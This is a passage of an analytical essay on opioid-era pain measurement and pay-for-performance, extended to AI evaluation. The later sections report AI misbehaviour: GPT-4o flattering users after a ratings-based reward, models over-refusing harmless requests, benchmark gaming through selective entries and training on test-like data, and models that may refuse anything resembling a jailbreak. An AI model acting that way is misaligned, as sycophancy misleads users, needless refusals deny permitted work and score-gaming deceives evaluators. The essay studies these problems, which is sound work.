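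The article, which Physician's Weekly also ran, concerns a 101-page guide to pain that the Joint Commission published in December 2001 with the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies support. The guide's list of common misconceptions included the idea that opioids will make patients in pain addicted. It described the true risk as unknown but "thought to be quite low", and advised doctors to use long-acting opioids when possible. It mentioned the fifth vital sign five times, and in one place described checking pain along with the vital signs as useful in some settings.

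The guide and its advice were not part of the standards, and a hospital could ignore both and keep its accreditation. But a manager preparing for an inspection would want to know what the inspectors' organization considered good practice. Pellegrini acknowledges that the Joint Commission included the veterans' fifth-vital-sign program in the examples it released with the standards. It removed that example in 2002, after people raised concerns.

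Many readers also understood the standards as a demand for numbers. The magazine Medical Economics printed a doctor's complaint that the standards were well intentioned but "as wrongheaded as they can be", and it listed emphasizing "the quantitative aspects of pain" as one of their aims. Economists who later studied the opioid crisis wrote that the standards required doctors to assess pain along with the other vital signs, which Baker says they did not. If careful researchers with no inspection to pass read the standards that way, hospital managers could easily have done the same.

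The inspections may have led hospitals to turn pain ratings into treatment rules. According to Baker, inspectors in 2016 checked whether a hospital had a policy on pain and whether its staff followed it. A hospital could prove from its charts that staff had followed a policy such as "treat every rating of 4 or more within an hour", but it would have trouble proving that they had followed one that said "use clinical judgment". Managers who wanted an easy inspection had a reason to write numerical rules even though the standards contained none. This is an inference from how the inspections worked, and nobody has counted how many hospitals wrote such rules.

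A rule can also affect practice after it is repealed. Baker noted in 2016 that some hospitals might still be assessing pain in every patient, seven years after the Joint Commission dropped that requirement for most of them.

The pressure was not equally strong everywhere, though. Relias Media's *Joint Commission sets new pain agenda* quoted one commentator who said, when the standards came out, that they put hospitals on notice but that many would "slide by with a minimal effort". Doctors at the veterans' clinic mostly disregarded the rating, which suggests that this prediction was realistic. Both defenders and critics of the standards can point to real hospitals that support their view.

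Critics have shown that the Joint Commission helped spread the message that doctors should measure pain routinely, and also that they shouldn't worry too much about addiction. The second message could have increased prescribing even without scores. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* describes the standards as well intended but shaped by a mistaken view of how addictive opioids are. If doctors had heard instead that addiction was common, a pain rating of 8 might have led to more careful examinations and fewer prescriptions. The episode is therefore less useful as a test of scoring, because doctors were given bad advice on how to respond to the scores.

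### OxyContin and the triplicate states

Of the proposed causes of the opioid crisis, marketing has the strongest evidence. Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in January 1996. Each tablet held enough for 12 hours, but crushing it released the whole dose at once. Purdue promoted the drug to family doctors for chronic pain unrelated to cancer and falsely told them that it had a low potential for abuse. Sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000, before the Joint Commission's standards took effect.

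The effect of OxyContin's launch is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the late 1990s, because Purdue launched the drug nationwide. Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, found a way to isolate that effect in documents from lawsuits against the company. Five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe drugs like OxyContin on special triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy another, and the third went to a state agency that monitored for irregularities. Doctors disliked the extra work and the government oversight. Purdue's market research before the launch recommended promoting OxyContin only to doctors in states without this requirement.

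Alpert and colleagues compared the two groups of states from 1983 to 2017, using a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified notation, their equation is

D(s, t) = a(s) + g(t) + b(t) × N(s) + error.

D(s, t) is the number of drug overdose deaths per 100,000 people in state s in year t. The term a(s) accounts for permanent differences between states, and g(t) accounts for whatever affects all states in a given year. N(s) is 1 for states without a triplicate program in 1996 and 0 for the five states with one. So b(t) measures how much more the overdose death rate had changed by year t in the states open to Purdue's marketing than in the triplicate states.

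Before 1996, overdose deaths followed similar trends in the two groups and were higher in the triplicate states. Shortly after OxyContin's launch, they began to climb much faster in the other states. In 2000 those states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Alpert and colleagues estimate that having a triplicate program at the time of the launch would have spared the other states 34% of their overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017, and 45% of those involving opioids.

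The lack of marketing, rather than the forms themselves, seems to have protected the triplicate states. All five abolished their programs by 2004, but their deaths continued to grow more slowly. Michigan and Indiana had abolished their triplicate programs in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch, and OxyContin use and deaths rose there much as they did in states that had never had such a program. Members of the Michigan health plan therefore lived in a state fully exposed to OxyContin, which could explain much of the increase researchers observed there after 2001.

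The comparison rests on five states, so some other difference between them and the remaining states could explain the result. Alpert and colleagues checked for differences in economic conditions, city populations and other opioid policies, and none explained it. They also repeatedly assigned triplicate status to states at random and rarely got an effect as large as the one they found for the actual triplicate states.

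Their most persuasive check involves hydrocodone, another widely used opioid. Most triplicate programs did not cover it because the law then placed it in a less restricted class. The amount of hydrocodone per person was almost identical in the two groups of states throughout the period. If people in the triplicate states had been less interested in opioids, they should have used less hydrocodone too.

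This evidence shows that marketing mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show how much pain scoring mattered. The Joint Commission's standards applied in both Texas and Ohio. If they raised deaths equally in every state, the whole effect would appear in g(t), the term for things that affect all states, and none in b(t). A study built this way could find a large effect of OxyContin whether the standards had caused thousands of deaths or none. Alpert and colleagues mention the standards as one possible cause of the crisis but don't test them.

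The remaining 55% of opioid deaths also shouldn't be attributed to pain scoring by default. They include deaths from heroin, deaths from opioids that were on the market before OxyContin, and deaths that would have occurred even if rates had stayed at early-1990s levels. And scoring and marketing together could have caused some prescriptions that neither would have caused alone, because a doctor who has just recorded a pain score of 8 may be more receptive to a sales representative with a new pain treatment.

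Hospitals in the triplicate states had to follow the same standards as hospitals elsewhere, but doctors there prescribed far less OxyContin. So asking patients about pain was not enough to cause the heavy OxyContin prescribing seen in other states. Hydrocodone, however, was equally common in both groups of states, and a national change in how doctors treated pain could have raised its use everywhere.

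### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the 2001 standards on opioid prescribing. A researcher would need similar hospitals that the standards did not cover for comparison, and these are hard to find because the Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals. The hospitals it did not accredit probably differed from the rest in other ways too.

Researchers might get around this by comparing veterans' hospitals with others during the gap between the veterans' rule and the Joint Commission's standards. They could also compare hospitals that inspectors visited early with those they visited late. Both designs have problems, because veterans differ from other patients and many hospitals began preparing before 2001. But either would be more informative than another comparison of national prescribing before and after 2001.

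The veterans' rule of 1999 seems to have changed little at the clinic researchers studied, and no study so far links the rule itself to an increase in opioid prescribing across the veterans' system. People who cite it as a case of measurement causing overprescribing are claiming much more than the data show. It is a better example of a compulsory measure that staff learned to fill in and ignore.

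The case against the 2001 standards is stronger. Several before-and-after studies found that hospitals gave more pain treatment afterwards, including more opiates, and in Florida oversedation doubled after a treatment rule based on pain ratings was introduced. Baker himself accepted in 2017 that the way hospitals applied the standards had contributed to the rise in opioid treatment. According to *Cancer pain assessment and management*, the Joint Commission now tells hospitals that numeric ratings alone are inadequate for monitoring pain. The standards therefore probably increased opioid use somewhat, at least inside hospitals. It is unknown how much they added to take-home prescriptions, which were already rising, helped by a powerful sales campaign.

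Neither rule rewarded hospitals for lower pain ratings, so any pressure to lower them came from the hospitals' own policies or staff. Medicare later tied payments to patients' answers about pain, which provides a more direct test of what happens when hospitals earn money for better scores.

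## Did paying hospitals on pain scores change prescribing?

From October 2012 to September 2017, patients' answers about pain affected Medicare's payments to about 3,000 general hospitals. Most researchers who have checked found that opioids didn't improve those answers, though people who blame the payments for excess opioid prescriptions usually assume they did. The payments could still have increased prescribing if doctors believed that opioids would improve the scores.

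### How much money depended on the answers

About 73% of surveyed patients said they had needed pain medicine during their stay, according to *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse*, a presentation by two Medicare officials (Tefera and Lehrman, 2016). Only those patients answered the other two pain questions, choosing never, sometimes, usually or always. None of the three questions mentioned opioids.

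Medicare counted only the "always" answers, so a hospital got no credit for moving a patient from "never" to "usually", although that patient had probably suffered more than most. The patients easiest to move to "always" were presumably those whose pain was usually under control already, and they had the least to gain from a stronger drug.

Each year Medicare withheld a percentage of every hospital's basic inpatient payments, scored the hospitals on a range of measures, and returned the money according to their scores. Part of the total score was for patient experience, which had eight dimensions, including pain. Tefera and Lehrman multiply these shares together to find how much of a hospital's payments depended on pain. The table applies their method to all five years. GAO's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the withheld share grew.

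| Fiscal year | Share withheld | Weight of patient experience | Share of payments that depended on pain | Amount per $100 million of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.0% | 30% | 0.038% | $37,500 |
| 2014 | 1.25% | 30% | 0.047% | $46,900 |
| 2015 | 1.5% | 30% | 0.056% | $56,300 |
| 2016 | 1.75% | 25% | 0.055% | $54,700 |
| 2017 | 2.0% | 25% | 0.063% | $62,500 |

Even in 2017, if a hospital received $100 million, the amount that depended on its pain scores was less than one nurse's annual pay. Tefera and Lehrman concluded that the program contained no incentive to prescribe opioids.

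That arithmetic is a little too simple. Each of the eight dimensions carried 10 of the 100 points for patient experience, and the other 20 rewarded consistency, which depended on the hospital's weakest dimension. Pain was therefore worth 10% of the patient-experience score at most hospitals, but up to 30% where it was the weakest dimension.

Medicare also had to pay out everything it withheld, so a hospital with a good score got back more than it had given up. If the average hospital scored 40 out of 100, each point would return 2.5 times as much as it would if a hospital needed a perfect 100 to get its money back. The gap between the worst and best possible pain results in 2017 would then be about $125,000 per $100 million in payments if pain was worth a tenth of the patient-experience score, and $375,000 if it was worth 30%. Even the larger sum is small for a hospital of that size. GAO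 found that for most hospitals the total bonus or penalty across all measures was less than 0.5% of the payments it applied to.

### Why doctors could feel more pressure than hospitals did

The payment formula applied to hospitals, but hospitals could pass the pressure on to individual doctors. Steve Diaz, an emergency doctor and chief medical officer in Maine, told KFF Health News that hospitals commonly based part of doctors' pay on patient ratings (*Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers*). Medicare strongly discouraged hospitals from using the survey to judge individual staff. But Tefera and Lehrman acknowledge that Medicare could not prevent a hospital from matching survey answers to its own records of who had treated each patient and which drugs the patient got.

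A hypothetical hospital with 200 doctors and $100 million in Medicare inpatient payments would have had $62,500 depending on its pain scores in 2017 under Medicare's formula, or about $310 per doctor. If the hospital made $10,000 of each doctor's pay depend on patient ratings, and gave pain an eighth of the weight, $1,250 of each doctor's pay would depend on pain scores. That is four times the Medicare amount per doctor, and it would affect the doctor's own income rather than the hospital's budget.

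Dividing the answers among doctors also gives each patient much more effect on the score. Tefera and Lehrman's figures of 3.1 million completed surveys and 4,193 hospitals imply about 740 surveys per hospital a year, of which roughly 540 would include answers about pain. One dissatisfied patient changes the hospital's score by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the hospital splits those 540 patients among 50 doctors, each doctor has about 11, and one dissatisfied patient changes the doctor's score by about 9 points. A doctor who refuses someone oxycodone has good reason to worry about such a score, even though it mostly reflects chance.

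Similarly, an AI regulator could decide what a company gains or loses from its headline safety score, but it would struggle to stop the company from basing engineers' bonuses on that score.

Many of the doctors who complained about the survey treated patients who never received it. HCAHPS covers only adults who stay in hospital at least one night, so emergency patients could get it if they were admitted but not if they went home the same day. Diaz is an emergency doctor, and so is Joan Papp of Cleveland, who told KFF Health News that the federal government was pushing doctors to prescribe. The American College of Emergency Physicians was among the groups that lobbied against the pain questions, according to the U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group. If emergency doctors felt pressure over patients they sent home, it came from other satisfaction surveys that hospitals chose to use or from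 a mistaken idea of what Medicare was measuring, and changing Medicare's formula would not remove either source of pressure.

### Whether more opioids raised the score

Michigan hospitals that prescribed more opioids after surgery did not get better pain scores. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores*, compared 47 hospitals by the opioids their surgical patients obtained from pharmacies within 30 days of going home. The data covered more than 31,000 patients from 2012 to 2014, according to Gregory, in *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores*.

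Lee and colleagues converted the drugs into equivalent amounts of oral morphine and sorted the hospitals into fifths. According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, the nine lowest-prescribing hospitals averaged under 356 milligrams per patient, or about 47 small oxycodone tablets. The nine highest averaged over 465 milligrams, or about 62 tablets. The pain score was 69.5 in the lowest group and 69.1 in the highest. The researchers still found no relationship between prescribing and pain scores after they adjusted for each hospital's mix of cases, patients' other illnesses and earlier long-term opioid use.

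The comparison is good evidence that surgeons could send patients home with fewer tablets without hurting their hospital's score. It is weaker evidence about drugs given on the ward, because the survey asks about pain during the stay, while Lee and colleagues counted what patients took home. The patients in the study also all had the same insurer, while the scores came from each hospital's patients generally. Hospitals with poor scores might also have prescribed more in the hope of raising them, which would hide any benefit to scores from prescribing more.

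Anupam Jena and colleagues (2016) studied Medicare patients and found slightly more opioid prescribing at hospitals with better pain scores. Critics had expected a relationship in this direction, but KFF Health News reported that the researchers cautioned that the difference was small and could have other causes.

Mazurenko, Blackburn and colleagues (2020) compared individual patients. They linked 17,691 survey responses to medical records from 11 Midwestern hospitals between 2011 and 2016, leaving out surgical patients. They then matched patients who received opioids in the hospital with similar patients who did not. Both groups rated their care about equally. Among patients in moderate pain, those who received opioids rated their pain control about 4.5 percentage points lower, but that one result may be due to chance because the researchers looked separately at four levels of pain.

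The main problem with these comparisons is that people in worse pain get more opioids and are also harder to satisfy. Matching can't fully solve this, and if the records don't capture all of that difference, opioids will look less helpful than they are. A sudden change in a hospital's prescribing rules provides a cleaner test. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient Satisfaction Scores*, studied a New York hospital system that in October 2018 adopted a policy of prescribing fewer opioids. Prescriptions after keyhole hip surgery fell by 56.5%, and patients' satisfaction didn't change significantly. However, only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery after the new policy, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in satisfaction.

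Satisfaction did rise at the Florida cancer hospital that began treating patients by their pain ratings. Aggressive treatment may therefore please patients where staff had been neglecting pain, although that hospital made other changes besides changing doses. By the 2010s American hospitals gave opioids freely, and a patient who already had enough relief would notice the nausea, constipation and drowsiness from a larger dose more than any extra comfort. The studies suggest that prescribing more at that point did little or nothing to raise a hospital's score.

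### What doctors believed

Andrew Kolodny, who led Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, told KFF Health News that studies of this kind missed the point. He argued that many doctors think painkillers raise a hospital's ratings, and that this belief adds to the pressure to prescribe even if it is wrong.

The American Medical Association's *Patient satisfaction surveys need to better address pain management* describes a survey in which 98% of the participating physicians said they felt more pressure to treat pain, and 74% said satisfaction surveys had increased the pressure on them to prescribe opioids. One wrote of facing consequences from the hospital for refusing narcotics to a patient with many earlier prescriptions. Yet only 24% said that asking patients about pain control might unintentionally drive addiction. KFF Health News mentions a 2014 survey of about 150 doctors in which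 almost half said that pressure for better scores had led them to give unnecessary or inappropriate treatment, including strong painkillers.

Some doctors also greatly overestimated the money involved. *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* quotes a hospitalist, a doctor who treats only inpatients, who said that hospitals are audited on whether patients' pain was well controlled and that otherwise "a hospital does not get paid." In fact, a hospital with the worst possible pain score still received nearly all its money. The hospitalist's colleagues focused on avoiding dissatisfied answers to the pain question, whatever dose that took. If many doctors shared the hospitalist's belief, the true size of the penalty hardly affected what they did.

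For *The Association of Patient Satisfaction-Based Incentives with Primary Care Physician Opioid Prescribing* (2018), Carrico, Mahoney and colleagues emailed all 1,404 members of the Colorado Academy of Family Physicians and got 146 replies (10.4%). Of the 39 doctors with financial incentives based on patient satisfaction, 14 (36%) said satisfaction surveys had at least a slight impact on their opioid prescribing, compared with 8 (12%) of the 66 whose workplaces used surveys without incentives.

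The difference is probably not due to chance, though with groups this small the true gap could plausibly be from 7 to 41 percentage points. But doctors who resented the surveys may have been more likely to reply, and clinics that pay for satisfaction may differ from other clinics in other ways. Carrico and colleagues also didn't ask whether the surveys made doctors prescribe more or less. Most presumably meant more, but a doctor who learned that patients value a longer conversation might have prescribed less. And since these were family physicians, they probably weren't thinking of Medicare's hospital survey.

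A false belief about scores can survive for years because doctors get almost no useful feedback. If giving an opioid raised the share of "always" answers from 70% to 75%, a doctor would need about 1,250 surveyed patients who received one and 1,250 similar patients who didn't to detect the difference reliably. At 11 surveyed patients a year, that would take more than two centuries. Patients who don't get the pills they wanted may complain on the spot, while those who get them rarely do, so the doctor's daily experience seems to confirm the belief.

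Doctors' reports are still weak evidence about their prescribing. Most people dislike having their customers grade them, and a patient survey that someone else imposed is a convenient explanation for prescriptions a doctor now regrets. None of these surveys of doctors compared what they said with what they prescribed.

### Whether hospitals responded to the money

Researchers have looked more closely at whether the payment program changed hospitals' scores. GAO found no apparent shift in quality trends in the program's first years. The 20 officials it interviewed at eight hospitals said the program reinforced work they were already doing but didn't lead to major changes. Ryan, Burgess and colleagues (2015), in *The early effects of Medicare's mandatory hospital pay-for-performance program*, likewise found that quality didn't improve when the incentives began, and they found no sign that hospitals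 had improved patient experience in advance.

In 2017, Ryan and other colleagues published results for the program's first four years. According to AONL, an association of nurse leaders, patient experience improved about as much at hospitals outside the program as at those in it. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association was not surprised, because the measures had been public for years before Medicare tied payments to them. If that is the reason, hospitals had already made most of the easy improvements in response to publication, and the payments added little.

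A difference-in-differences study in 2021 found an improvement in pain management scores under the program, but in no other measure of patient experience. We would expect this if hospitals had found an easy way to raise that score, but it could also be chance. If a program has no effect on eight independent measures, the usual statistical test will show an improvement in at least one of them about 18% of the time. The finding also doesn't show whether hospitals treated pain better, explained it better or prescribed more opioids.

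These studies also can't rule out the harm Kolodny described. If doctors prescribed more because they wrongly thought it would raise scores, prescriptions would rise while scores stayed flat, so detecting the harm requires data on prescriptions.

The economist Edward Norton and his colleagues found more evidence that hospitals responded to money. *Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton, Li and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much each hospital's future payments would change if it improved slightly on a given measure. The payment formula is so complicated that the change was often zero. *Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Norton, 2024) reports that hospitals with nothing to gain from better results treated between a quarter and a third of patients. For seven of the 15 measures tested, hospitals improved more when the reward was larger.

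The results of the Ryan and Norton studies are compatible. Ryan and colleagues compared hospitals inside the program with hospitals outside it, while Norton and colleagues compared hospitals inside the program with one another. Hospitals could have moved effort toward whatever paid them best without doing more in total, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts for someone with a fixed amount of time.

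Small rewards may also matter more than their size suggests. Norton, Lawton and Li (2020) followed about 2,700 hospitals from 2015 to 2018 and found that improvement jumped as soon as the reward rose above zero. Larger rewards brought more improvement, but not in proportion. A reward of 0.06% of payments can therefore be enough to change a hospital's behavior. However, the study tested only patients' survival after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and Medicare's spending per patient. Managers may care about deaths for reasons largely unrelated to the bonus, and might not react the same way to a pain score.

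The national trend gives little support to the idea that paying hospitals on pain scores fueled the opioid epidemic. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, American opioid prescribing peaked in 2012, the year the payments began, and fell throughout the five years in which pain scores affected them. The payments began too late to explain the rise, and at most they slowed the decline.

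### Why Medicare removed the questions from the formula

The government justified the removal by pointing to what doctors believed. In July 2016, according to HealthLeaders, the health department said that payments had "a very limited connection" to the pain questions, but that it wanted to reduce even the perception of financial pressure to overprescribe. The American Hospital Association had made the same argument to Medicare in April. It conceded that the questions might be a small part of a hospital's score, but said that clinicians saw the link to payment as encouragement to provide pain medication, and that suspending the link would "send a clear signal".

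CMS (2016) finalized the change that November, saying it was acting "in an abundance of caution" and knew of no scientific studies supporting an association between the pain scores and opioid prescribing. Read literally, this was too strong, because Jena and colleagues had reported a weak association in June. Lee and colleagues' contrary result didn't appear until the following year, so CMS decided with very little research either way.

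CMS kept publishing the pain scores because they were the only nationally comparable data on how well hospitals managed pain, including differences between groups of patients. Its decision to stop basing payments on them seems reasonable on the evidence it had. The payments had produced little visible improvement in patients' experience, so ending them for pain gave up little. If doctors were prescribing because of a mistaken belief about the money, removing the money was a simple way to correct that belief. But hospitals that had tied doctors' pay to patient ratings could keep doing so.

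CMS said in its announcement that there was "no empirical evidence" of harm, but this was partly because data were lacking. *Mandated report* (2019), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that Medicare monitored opioids in its pharmacy drug benefit but not in hospital stays. Medicare made a single payment for each stay, which covered any drugs given, so it had no running count of them. MedPAC suggested linking pharmacy prescriptions to the hospital where a patient first received opioids. It also thought that concern about patients' experience might influence a doctor's choice of painkiller more than price did.

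No published study appears to have measured whether the removal reduced prescribing. The economists Dhaval Dave, Kosali Simon and Rosalie Pacula, with Erin Taylor of the RAND Corporation, received a federal grant for a project in this area, but its page at the NBER, an American economics research organization, lists no findings. A simple before-and-after comparison would not settle the question, because national guidelines published in the spring of 2016 also recommended that doctors prescribe less. The change also has no clear start date, because Medicare adjusts payments about two years after the care it measures. When it announced the removal in November 2016, patients had already given most of the answers that would otherwise have affected payments the following October.

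Norton's calculations suggest a better design, which is to compare hospitals that could have gained from a slightly better pain score before the removal with hospitals that could not. The removal took no incentive away from the second group, so if the payments had been increasing prescriptions, prescriptions should have fallen faster in the first group. But doctors would rarely have known which group their hospital was in. If they were responding to a mistaken belief about the money, prescriptions could have fallen equally in both.

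## Do AI scores rise without models becoming safer?

Hospitals don't seem to have been able to improve their pain scores by prescribing opioids. AI developers can easily raise some of their scores, and researchers have measured by how much. Most of these measurements are from tests of how capable or likeable a model is, because outside China no developer has yet needed a safety score to sell anything. There is less evidence on safety scores, and much of it concerns what the tests measure.

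### Entering many versions and publishing one

The best-documented case is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million of these comparisons and found that companies could test unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

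Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. But for their main experiment, they simply entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other companies' models in between.

On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a comparison between them with probability

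1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 17-point lead therefore means winning 52.4% of the time. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical entries would differ by 17 points or more roughly one time in four. Arena correctly replied that the gap was ordinary statistical noise, but developers can benefit from that noise by discarding their lower scores. With the same margins of error, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points above its true level on average, enough to pass several competitors.

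The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, which can't both be right. Arena objected that the result depended on a spread the researchers had assumed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. Arena seems closer to the truth about luck alone, because new votes don't favor the version that was lucky earlier.

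Selecting the best-scoring version can raise a score more when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had both looked good in their internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, and nine models ranked between them. A developer that releases the higher-scoring version serves its customers, provided that Arena's users want what those customers want and the developer sells the version it tested.

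In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place on a leaderboard, and people who tried it couldn't see why. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. A buyer who relied on the leaderboard would have got a different version from the one that earned the score.

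Arena has since tightened its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, developers may still test several versions privately, but Arena marks a pre-tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

### Learning the test

Developers can also train their models on data they receive from Arena. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from Arena. When they raised that share from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions resembling those on Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

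Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had already pointed out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes mostly from models that weren't trained to do well on ArenaHard, and it might not hold for one that was. The experiment is good evidence that training on similar questions can double a score without making a model much better in general, but weaker evidence about how far a developer could raise a model's score on Arena itself.

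Contamination, a cruder version of the problem, happens when the exact test questions leak into a model's training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new problems to match a popular set of school math problems. Some families of models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Scores tended to drop further for models that were better at reproducing the old problems.

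Both experiments concern capability or users' preferences. Few similar measurements exist for safety tests, partly because MLCommons and others keep their official prompts secret. Secrecy prevents leaks, but a developer could still use the kind of training that Singh and colleagues tried.

### When users' approval became the target

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users noticed that it had started to flatter them. It praised bad ideas, agreed with people's doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

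In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts a similar result when someone adds a reward for one easily measured task.

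The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it because the measured results were good.

User ratings of GPT-4o are the closest AI counterpart to the hospitals' satisfaction surveys, since the people giving the ratings were also the people who might be harmed. A user who plans to stop taking medication may well give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic reply. However, OpenAI changed several things in the same update, so we have only the company's own estimate of how much rewarding the model for these ratings contributed to the problem. The episode also shows that a company can quickly reverse this kind of mistake when millions of people can see it. Slightly worse advice about a rare illness would probably have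 attracted less attention.

### Refusing more

When critics describe how a safety score could rise without a model becoming safer, they most often mention refusals of harmless requests. Researchers can measure these directly by writing safe requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and counting how many the model refuses. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used 250 such requests. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright and partly refused another 22%.

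Models with low violation rates also tend to refuse more harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested more than two dozen models on dangerous requests and on harmless ones that resembled them. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean that the models came in exactly the same order on both.

Such a correlation doesn't mean the trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose a model gives every request a danger rating and refuses those above a cutoff. The ratings of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. A developer can lower the violation rate by lowering the cutoff, which also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, or by training the model to distinguish the two kinds of request better, which moves the curves further apart.

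| Model | Harmful requests it answers | Harmless requests it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original, cutoff halfway between the averages | 16% | 16% |
| Original, cutoff one standard deviation lower | 2% | 50% |
| Better model, averages four standard deviations apart, cutoff halfway | 2% | 2% |

The last two models have the same violation rate, so a score based only on that rate would be the same for both, even though one of them refuses half of all harmless requests.

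Leading developers have moved toward the bottom row. In 2025 Anthropic reported needless refusals on well under 1% of the ordinary harmless requests in its own tests, although those requests are easier than the harmless but harmful-looking ones in *XSTest*. Customers dislike refusals, and no required score pushed these developers to refuse more.

The clearest measured case of a safety score improving at the expense of something else is in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained and filtered models to score well with a program that rates how toxic a text is. The toxicity scores fell easily, but the models got worse at handling text about marginalized groups or written in their dialects, because the program tended to rate such text as toxic. When people read the outputs that the program still rated as toxic, they often disagreed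 with its ratings. Past a certain point, the researchers were mostly reducing the amount of text that the program wrongly rated as toxic.

A newer safety test may have found something similar. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight downloadable models 264 plain requests for harmful material, then the same requests disguised with known jailbreaks. Three models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones, even though the disguises are meant to get past safeguards. These models might be unusually robust, might have failed to interpret the disguised requests, or might have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of its content. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer could deliberately train a model to do the last of these.

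### China's pass marks in practice

China's pass marks are the closest thing to an experiment with a required safety score. Most of what outsiders know about how providers have responded comes from journalists.

The standard's 2024 forerunner, which already capped refusals of acceptable questions at 5%, was in use when the Financial Times published *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (July 2024). Employees of Chinese AI companies described to the newspaper how they removed problematic material from training data, built databases of forbidden keywords, and added software that replaced unacceptable answers as the model produced them. One employee said their company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its peers what to do, adjusted the model partly by guesswork, and passed months later.

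The ceiling on refusals seems to have worked during the tests, but providers may have ignored it afterward. One developer told the newspaper that models had to answer questions during testing, but that nobody was watching once they went live. Some companies had banned all questions about President Xi Jinping. A few unnamed employees can't establish how often providers ignored the ceiling, but a one-off test with no later checks would encourage them to do so.

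In January 2025, Wired found that the Chinese company DeepSeek used both filters and changes to the model itself to censor answers. In DeepSeek's own app, the R1 model would start to answer a sensitive question and then the answer would disappear, evidently because a separate program was screening the output. Copies running on other companies' computers had no such screen and answered more freely, but some of their answers still followed the Chinese government's line. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared models from China and elsewhere on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers.

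Chinese providers therefore changed their products substantially, in the direction the government wanted. How much of this the marks caused is unclear, because Chinese internet companies were censoring political material long before the standard existed. An effect on the hazards that safety regulators elsewhere would care about is even harder to find. TELUS Digital, a company that sells AI services to businesses, tried to jailbreak Chinese and Western models and found a gap of 7.7 percentage points between the two groups. The gap almost vanished after the company adjusted for the larger number of small models in the Chinese sample.

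That result gives no sign that the marks made Chinese models harder to misuse, but it isn't a fair test of the marks' effect. Testers outside China often run the downloadable versions of Chinese models, which lack the filters that a registered service uses. The standard's list of 31 risks also leaves out much of what jailbreakers ask for. A fair test would follow the same services before and after the standard took effect, using questions both on and off its list, but no one appears to have published one.

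### Whether safety tests measure safety

A score can also rise without any gaming if the test partly measures something other than safety. To look for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on ordinary capability tests, then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed it. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and on which better-informed models do better. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe, because a model that knows more biology also knows more about biological weapons.

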